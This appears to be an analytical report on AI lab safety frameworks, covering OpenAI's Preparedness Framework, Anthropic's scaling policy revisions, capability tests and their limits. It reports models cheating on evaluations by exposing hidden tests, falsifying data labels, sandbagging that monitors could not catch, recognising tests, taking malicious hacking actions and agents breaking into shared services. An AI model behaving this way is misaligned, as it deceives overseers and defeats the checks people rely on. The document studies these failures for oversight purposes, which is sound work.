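The Safety Advisory Group can judge only the evidence it receives. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI made a Preparedness team responsible for supplying that evidence. The team would study, test, monitor and forecast risks, and combine the results in regular reports to the group.

On August 17, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July. The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*), which Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) connects to the company's preparations to sell shares to the public. OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for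 AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its story.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both describe senior people who each handle one subject. Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, would now concentrate on AI systems that improve themselves. It also lists three earlier safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved since 2024 (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, had recently left the company.

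After the change, specialists inside research teams may learn about a new ability sooner than a separate team would. But they may also depend more on the people whose models they assess, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a danger that spans several subjects. The July attack combined hacking, autonomy and communication between agents, but only hacking appears in the spokesperson's list. Jain could bring the evidence together, since all three leaders report to her. The current Preparedness Framework gives the team no formal part in decisions, so OpenAI could reorganise the team without breaking a rule.

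### Could a more precise rule remove the problem?

In all these cases, OpenAI decided what an ambiguous rule meant while also standing to lose from a stricter reading. This can bias the results even when its staff act in good faith. People who believe a model is safe, and who have worked for months to release it, will tend to find the convenient reading more natural. The zero-day condition for Critical makes this easier because a model must meet every part of it. A company can therefore avoid the halt by resolving a single doubt in its own favour, such as what counts as "many" or "hardened".

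An obvious remedy is to replace such words with numbers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 commentary, had already called the High threshold for hacking "pretty vague". But OpenAI has some good arguments for relying on judgement. Its scores on the capture-the-flag exercise almost tripled in three months, so a pass mark that looked demanding in August could have been too low by November. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the answers. And existing tests would have missed hundreds of agents organising an attack through a storage service, because nobody had thought to test for it.

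Loss of control is even harder to quantify. The Institute for Security and Technology argued, in commenting on OpenAI's proposals to policymakers, that metrics for this risk do not yet exist. OpenAI likewise says it is difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

OpenAI has since proposed a more precise measure for safety limits that all labs would share. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that the company would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values would be hard to compare across labs and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated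 its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and the company can still control the result even though the measure is exact.

These difficulties justify using judgement, but not leaving it to the company or keeping the reasons private. OpenAI could explain its reading of a disputed term before it knows which reading would suit a new model. It could also publish its finding on each element of a definition, including for research models it doesn't plan to release.

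OpenAI already has a sensible rule for uncertain cases. Its Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra in August. But in February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as below the autonomy threshold, although it had no definitive test. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have treated the model as having both abilities. Under its own reading of the framework, large-scale internal use would then have required safeguards against misalignment.

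## Can tests and reviews keep up with the newest models?

Tests and reviews can't reliably keep up with the newest models. Testers can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, as OpenAI's did when they placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking. But testers now find it much harder to show that a model lacks such an ability, and a lab needs that evidence before it can safely proceed with ordinary safeguards. By mid-2026 the strongest models scored near the top of several standard tests and often recognised when they were being tested. They were also improving fast enough to change considerably between scheduled reviews.

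### What a low score can prove

Testers can rarely check for a catastrophic ability directly, so they choose an easier task that any model with that ability could do. If the model fails the easier task, even with good tools and instructions, it almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability.

METR could base its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, on the model's limited abilities. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model would fail about half the tasks that take an expert that long. A model with that failure rate is very unlikely to automate AI research, and METR considered it a low-risk step up from its predecessors.

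A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes an expert, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and finds the point where the chance is 50%. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes an expert ten hours.

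The method needs tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly everything, the curve never falls to 50% within the range of the tasks, and the horizon has to be guessed by extending the curve beyond them. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take an expert eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model soon reached "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. That result is consistent with a horizon of 17 hours or 100, so a lab that had set a threshold at 40 hours couldn't tell from the test whether the model had crossed it.

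Other tests have reached their ceilings too. Models' success rate on CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce published research from the original code and data, was about 20% in 2024, and the test was saturated fifteen months later. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI, finds that models now take only months to saturate tests that the designers expected to stay hard for years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires two tests the company had used to assess High ability in hacking, because they no longer distinguish between strong models.

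A saturated test does no harm if the lab has already classified its models as above the threshold the test was for. The lab needs harder tests for the next threshold, and it has some for hacking. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set from Irregular, the testing contractor, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest. Harder tests are scarcer for long research tasks, because someone has to build a project that takes an expert weeks and then find out how long experts actually take.

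A low score can also come from the test itself. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical problems in biological work, where a score of 80% would suggest High ability. Astra scored below that, at 63%, but only because it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to be cautious, the score rose to 90%. In another biology test, about which proteins bind to each other, Astra scored 0% and the weaker Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI is retiring that test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out a hidden fact about the answers from a label in the testing software.

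### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's interim submission included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

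| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the reliable range |

Each method makes an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task properly, so it may underrate the model. Counting it as success treats finding the answers as equal to days of engineering. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data hardly limited the estimate.

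The choice of method also changes Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI ability, and both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The judgement was sensible, and no later evidence contradicts it. But relying on the trend means assuming that a new model follows it, and labs test new models partly to find out whether they do.

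METR also found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI's monitoring of internal deployments had caught the model cheating and hiding its misconduct, so METR expected the monitoring to catch worse tendencies too. But OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the ExploitGym test, in which agents took over a shared service on June 26, the day METR published its evaluation. The incidents METR heard about came from work that OpenAI monitored, so METR could not learn much from them about the rest.

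### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, made them in 27.7% at the high setting.

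Astra also looked much more honest than Sol in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra behaved well because it had noticed the test, the result would be weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Apollo had three days for the whole evaluation and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

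OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from a simulation based on 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff. Astra and Sol each wrote the next turn of past sessions, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. So noticing the test doesn't seem to explain the improvement, unless Astra often recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

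A model that suspects a test may also behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly prohibited using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and the Institute does not yet know how much this affected its choices. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake. But a model can be wrong about this. Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote that everything was simulated while it broke into a real company.

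### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Testers read a model's reasoning to find out what it did and why. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, helped write a paper in mid-2025 that called this method valuable but "fragile". With Astra, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning.

Astra often writes less than Sol and can do more without writing anything. The AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The estimate for Sol was under four minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also has more control over what it writes. When researchers asked the models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra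 succeeded in 60.9% of cases of moderate length and Sol in 16.1%.

This affects the scores as well as the monitoring, because a test measures a model's ability only if the model is trying. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but under 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

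Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the findings show what the model could do more than what it tends to do. When OpenAI asked it to underperform and mentioned only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it didn't hide that it was doing so. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always caught it secretly working on hard mathematics. The company says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't say where the limit is.

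In its June evaluation of Sol, METR warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has since planted a forbidden shortcut in some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra, a later model, never did. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's training worked. The company built several of its alignment tests after Astra's training had finished, so the model couldn't have learned to pass them. But when bad behaviour and readable reasoning decline together, testers lose some of the evidence they need to tell a better-behaved model from one that is better at avoiding detection. METR thinks tests before release can't settle this, because it takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

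### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

A model that speeds up AI research also shortens the time a lab has to prepare for the next model, so this threshold affects all the others. The evidence about it is unusually confusing, and Anthropic alone has published two findings that seem to conflict.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

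In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI.

Both findings can be true because the index measures who does the work, not how fast the company advances. Suppose, only as an illustration, that the percentages were shares of working time. If Claude instantly finished the 26% it leads, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If instead the work Claude leads went five times as fast, the 64% on which it only collaborates went 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% did not change, the whole would go about 1.7 times as fast, still short of doubling.

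Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. When some parts of a job speed up, the parts that don't come to take up most of the time. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Experiments also need computing power, which faster programming doesn't supply.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic says in its post on the index that its own models made the ratings. Those models may misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if the person gave directions aloud or spent days deciding what to try. A consistent error would affect the trend less than the level, but work habits and record-keeping may also have changed since February. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic would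 like other labs to reproduce the index, with outside validation.

Measuring the pace of progress has different weaknesses. Anthropic tracks capability with its own version of an index that Epoch AI made by combining many benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, an online summary of that group's work, explains that Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, so outsiders can't compare its scores directly with the public ones. It is also hard to separate AI's effect on the pace from the effect of more staff or computing power. A threshold that requires a sustained doubling will always register an acceleration late, because the doubling has to last for some time before anyone can call it sustained.

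The September finding may already be out of date. The website Globaia cites an independent METR assessment, dated November 5, that estimated progress at Anthropic had about doubled. According to this second-hand account, METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's mainly because METR included newer models that the company had not released. If so, a figure based on released models lagged behind the research inside the company.

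Estimates of individual productivity vary even more. Anthropic wrote in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder reports that the company thinks this overstates the productivity gain, and that the median staff estimate of their own gain was fourfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the code figure in several economic models and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

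| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Work that Claude leads | 26% in August | Whether research goes faster; unrecorded human direction |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | Quality of the code; work other than programming |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Median of 4 times | People's errors in judging their own speed |
| Kwa's estimate of researcher output | More than 2 times | A decline in the value of each line |
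| Pace of progress | No sustained doubling in September; about double in November, as Globaia reports METR's estimate | Recent acceleration; abilities that the benchmarks don't cover |

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR later updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make. It no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence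 but still found the conclusion inadequately supported, which does not mean that the risk was high.

OpenAI's evidence is similarly mixed. On September 3 it announced that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In one of the tests behind that finding, Astra had to find 41 real faults in OpenAI's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78%. OpenAI had recently replaced its older tests of research ability. One was close to saturation, and another contained problems that no model could have solved.

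Three days later, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI claimed that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The claim is compatible with the rating, because the Preparedness Framework sets High at roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is more than an intern. But OpenAI alone decides where its system falls between the two. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

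The writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data differently, arguing in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that results on the company's real research tasks had stayed flat. His argument is a reason not to treat the milestone as proof of acceleration, but it doesn't refute the claim, since a system can meet a fixed standard without improving quickly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Georgetown University research centre, describes an earlier version of this disagreement. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

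### What can change between two reviews

Even a perfect test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. If a measure of ability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over t months. The table illustrates what this means for a review schedule, using two doubling times close to published estimates for METR's time horizon. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, and METR estimates that it doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025.

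| Doubling time | Growth over 3 months | Growth over 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |

How far below a threshold a model needs to score depends on how much scores grow between reviews. If scores double every four months, a model at 50% of the threshold would reach it in four months, two months before a half-yearly review. To stay below the threshold until that review, it would have to score under about 35%. With quarterly reviews, it would have to score under about 60%.

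Real models improve less smoothly than the calculation assumes. Ability often jumps when a lab finishes a new model, and the whole jump may come a week after a review. Doubling a model's time horizon also doesn't necessarily double its danger. The calculation can therefore help estimate how quickly a score goes out of date, but it can't predict when a model will become dangerous.

Early frameworks scheduled tests by the amount of training as well as by the calendar. In 2023, Anthropic required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first framework required one after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for one after every sixfold increase. Unlike tests on a fixed schedule, these tests happen sooner when training speeds up. Anthropic also required tests every three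 months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

By this measure, Anthropic's admitted three-day delay in finishing one round of tests hardly mattered, because ability that doubles every four months grows by less than 2% in three days. Its later decision to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six could matter a good deal more. That change made rushed tests less likely but raised the possible growth between tests from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold.

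Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. In a 2026 policy proposal, it recommends that the law require one at least every six months, along with a system card for each new model or major new capability. OpenAI's current framework bases the timing of tests on deployments and forecasts instead of a fixed interval. Both companies can test more often than they promise, and reviews of new models cover some of the jumps in capability that a fixed schedule would miss.

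Outside reviews add further delay. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February report on May 8, after it had evaluated the much stronger Mythos Preview. METR also warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may publish time horizons some time after a model's release or skip some models.

### Treating a model as over the line

If a lab can't show that a model is below a threshold, it can treat the model as above it and apply the stricter safeguards while it continues to investigate. This lets the lab protect people without a precise measurement.

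Labs have several times adopted precautions without confirming that a model needed them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against help with biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later, and about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. It also rates Astra High in biology as a precaution. Astra passed the indicative score on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those may be saturated and says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

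As precautions around Astra, OpenAI paused some internal work and restricted access at the start of internal use. It also runs a monitor whenever Astra uses tools for customers, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. If a precautionary rating turns out to be wrong, a lab has interrupted work and used computing power unnecessarily, and some legitimate users have had a worse product. The public also learns less from such a rating, because "treated as High" could mean either that the model has a dangerous ability or that a test no longer works.

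Taken literally, the principle would put every future model over every threshold. OpenAI admits it probably couldn't tell if Astra deliberately did badly on a test, so a low score alone can't prove that Astra lacks an ability. To make the principle usable, a lab has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough. It could, for example, require a test on which the model still fails many tasks, a serious attempt to get the model's best performance, and a margin large enough to last until the next review. If any of these were missing, the lab would apply the stricter rating.

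By that standard, OpenAI's finding that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement needs more support than a score of 78% on one test and results on several others. Treating the model as High would have required little extra from the company, because the framework requires only security controls for High ability in this area, and Astra already had OpenAI's strictest controls because of its hacking ability. A Critical rating, the next level up, would halt development, so the company would have much more reason to demand proof before applying it.

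## What happens to a safety commitment when keeping it becomes costly?

A company may keep a burdensome safety commitment for as long as it can manage, then rewrite it before it would force a halt. For example, Anthropic built new safeguards in 2025 because its Responsible Scaling Policy required them, but in February 2026 it withdrew the policy's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Between August and November 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed valuable work, mostly when no written rule clearly required it.

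### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy matched levels of dangerous ability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central passage: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outruns its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

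The old policy also contained an exception in a footnote. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund show how the exception grew.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When the promise would not hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause training if safeguards fell behind | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
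| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | If a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay a "highly capable" model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if Anthropic is clearly in the lead | If Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

A second condition in Version 3.0 can also lead to a delay. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed those rivals' precautions. "Highly capable" means, in practice, that the model could fit two years of AI progress into one.

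Version 2.0 required Anthropic to pause unless it could point to a careless rival. Version 3.0 requires a delay only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon catch up, or strong evidence that all of them are careful. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell, and version 3.0 drops the requirement to pause in those cases.

Anthropic replaced the pause with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The goals have led to real work. One was to build an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed it on October 6, almost three months early. But a company can meet every goal on such a list without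 having to hold back a model.

Later revisions changed less. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 then let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report.

The new wording had its first serious test on November 10. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors that day that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It judged, though it was uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

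Under the 2025 policy, a model that could speed up progress this much would have belonged to a higher tier, and Anthropic would have had to either secure it well enough to stop a state from stealing it or pause. Given the finding, the company is now committed to continuing its security research, logging its AI development comprehensively and reporting on both. It might also have to delay if it were clearly in the lead, but Amodei wrote the same month that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

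### Would a pause by one company make the world less safe?

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each party acts sensibly given what the others do, but all would be better off cooperating. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports.

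A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, argued that Anthropic is being rational when it asks everyone to slow down but won't stop by itself. Using rough numbers, the commenter supposed that AI development has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads and a 60% chance if a careless one does, so the careful company would lower the chance by 20 percentage points if it stopped alone.

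The answer depends heavily on the company's opinion of itself. If its real figure is 65%, stopping loses only five points. Williams and Freund point out that a halt would be a credible signal of danger and could push governments to act, which might gain more than five points. Every lab can do this calculation with itself as the careful company, and they can't all be right.

The argument also fits some dangers better than others. If a rival sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, a terrorist Anthropic turns away can go to the rival, so Anthropic's caution prevents less harm. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the danger came from OpenAI's own model and network. A company that fails to contain its own agents adds to the total risk whatever its competitors do.

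Anthropic's claim that a pause would leave it behind depends on how long the pause lasts. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet Anthropic stayed among the leaders, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled. This is only partial evidence about the effect of a pause, since a company can keep using an unreleased model for research while its competitors catch up in the market.

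The argument is stronger when a halt could last much longer. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for AI models is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. If a policy required that level, the company could be stuck indefinitely. The argument is therefore a good reason to drop an open-ended commitment to stop, but not a commitment to short delays. Version 3.0 removed both, except where its conditions about rivals apply. Anthropic could have kept a commitment to pause for a fixed period, such as three months, after which its board would have to decide publicly whether to continue.

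The policy also states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had never had to choose between pausing and falling behind, but it changed the rule because it expected to face that choice.

### Did the promise ever bind?

The critics' main reply is that a promise to pause matters only when a lab has a strong reason not to pause, and competition is the main such reason. If the promise lapses under competition, it doesn't cover the case it was written for. Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI and Google when it made the promise in 2023, so it knew it had rivals.

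In 2023, Anthropic said it would pause if it could not meet its safety requirements in time. When it rewrote the policy in 2026, one of its three stated reasons was that the requirements at higher levels would be very hard to meet alone. Difficulty meeting the requirements, which was supposed to trigger a pause, had become a reason to drop the commitment to pause. Anthropic had foreseen this difficulty. It writes that it had hoped governments would have stepped in to help by the time its models reached those levels, but they had not.

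Few readers seem to have understood Anthropic's promise to pause as conditional, though defenders can point to the footnote's exception for careless rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that if Anthropic had meant to bind itself only when others did, it could have said so directly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the pause was always optional.

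The promise had an effect before Anthropic withdrew it. To meet the ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to do this work. That is the company's own account, but it's plausible because the work was expensive and the policy made it a condition of launching more capable models. The threat of a pause was effective while the company could avoid pausing by building safeguards.

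Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but came to see it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer an honest policy to a strict one that Anthropic would not follow.

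This argument is persuasive about honesty, but it assumes that Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway. A company that breaks a public promise faces criticism, resignations and perhaps regulation. Anthropic rewrote the promise in advance, so it faced some of these consequences in February, when the danger was still hypothetical and attracted less attention than it would have in a crisis.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

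OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

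This clause is better than Anthropic's in two respects. OpenAI remains bound until it can show that a rival has been careless, which is how Anthropic's version 2.0 worked. The public would also learn from the announcement that OpenAI had lowered its standard.

But the minimum this clause sets depends on the least strict competitor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that stop 50%. OpenAI could then stop only 51% and still be stricter. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and it can argue that anyone it refuses will use the rival's model instead. If several labs had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

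Like Anthropic's argument, the clause makes sense for misuse but very little for containment. OpenAI could fix this by limiting the clause to safeguards against malicious users. Anthropic's policy also has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

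### Correcting a rule or lowering it

Some revisions improve a rule because the company has learned something about the danger or its tests, while others lower the rule to match what the company already does. To tell them apart, an outsider can check when the change was made relative to a model's test results, what reasons the company gave, what replaced the old clause and who approved it. The table applies the first three checks to four changes recorded in Anthropic's notes.

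| Change | Timing | Stated reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: drops a required sixfold margin between a model and the next threshold | After a round of tests, part of which was not designed to establish the margin | Nobody can yet predict such margins with confidence | Informal estimates of how models will improve |
| March 2025: drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Within two months of first using ASL-3 safeguards | Thresholds don't group neatly into levels | A review of all thresholds at each upgrade |
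| May 2025: exempts sophisticated insiders from the thefts that ASL-3 security must prevent | The month it put ASL-3 into effect | The main dangers don't depend on an insider stealing a model | None |
| February 2026: drops the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher | Two weeks after saying this was increasingly hard to rule out | Thresholds proved ambiguous, and rivals might not follow | One higher threshold, plus Risk Reports |

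The October 2024 change looks most like a correction. Anthropic had fallen short of the rule, which is a warning sign, but its reason was true and concerned the science of testing, and it published the shortfall. The May 2025 exemption looks most like a rule lowered to fit practice. Anthropic argued that the bioweapons threat involved large numbers of users, who would be more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model. That argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, and the company acted on it only when the standard was about to apply.

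The change of February 2026 is harder to judge. If a model had crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On February 24, two weeks after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, the company removed both the threshold and the requirement to make that case. But it had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting until the threshold required one, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

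There is also evidence for Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with biological work, but more capable models were available by the time such studies finished. That is a good reason to change how the company measures a danger, but it doesn't explain why the consequences of finding one should be weaker.

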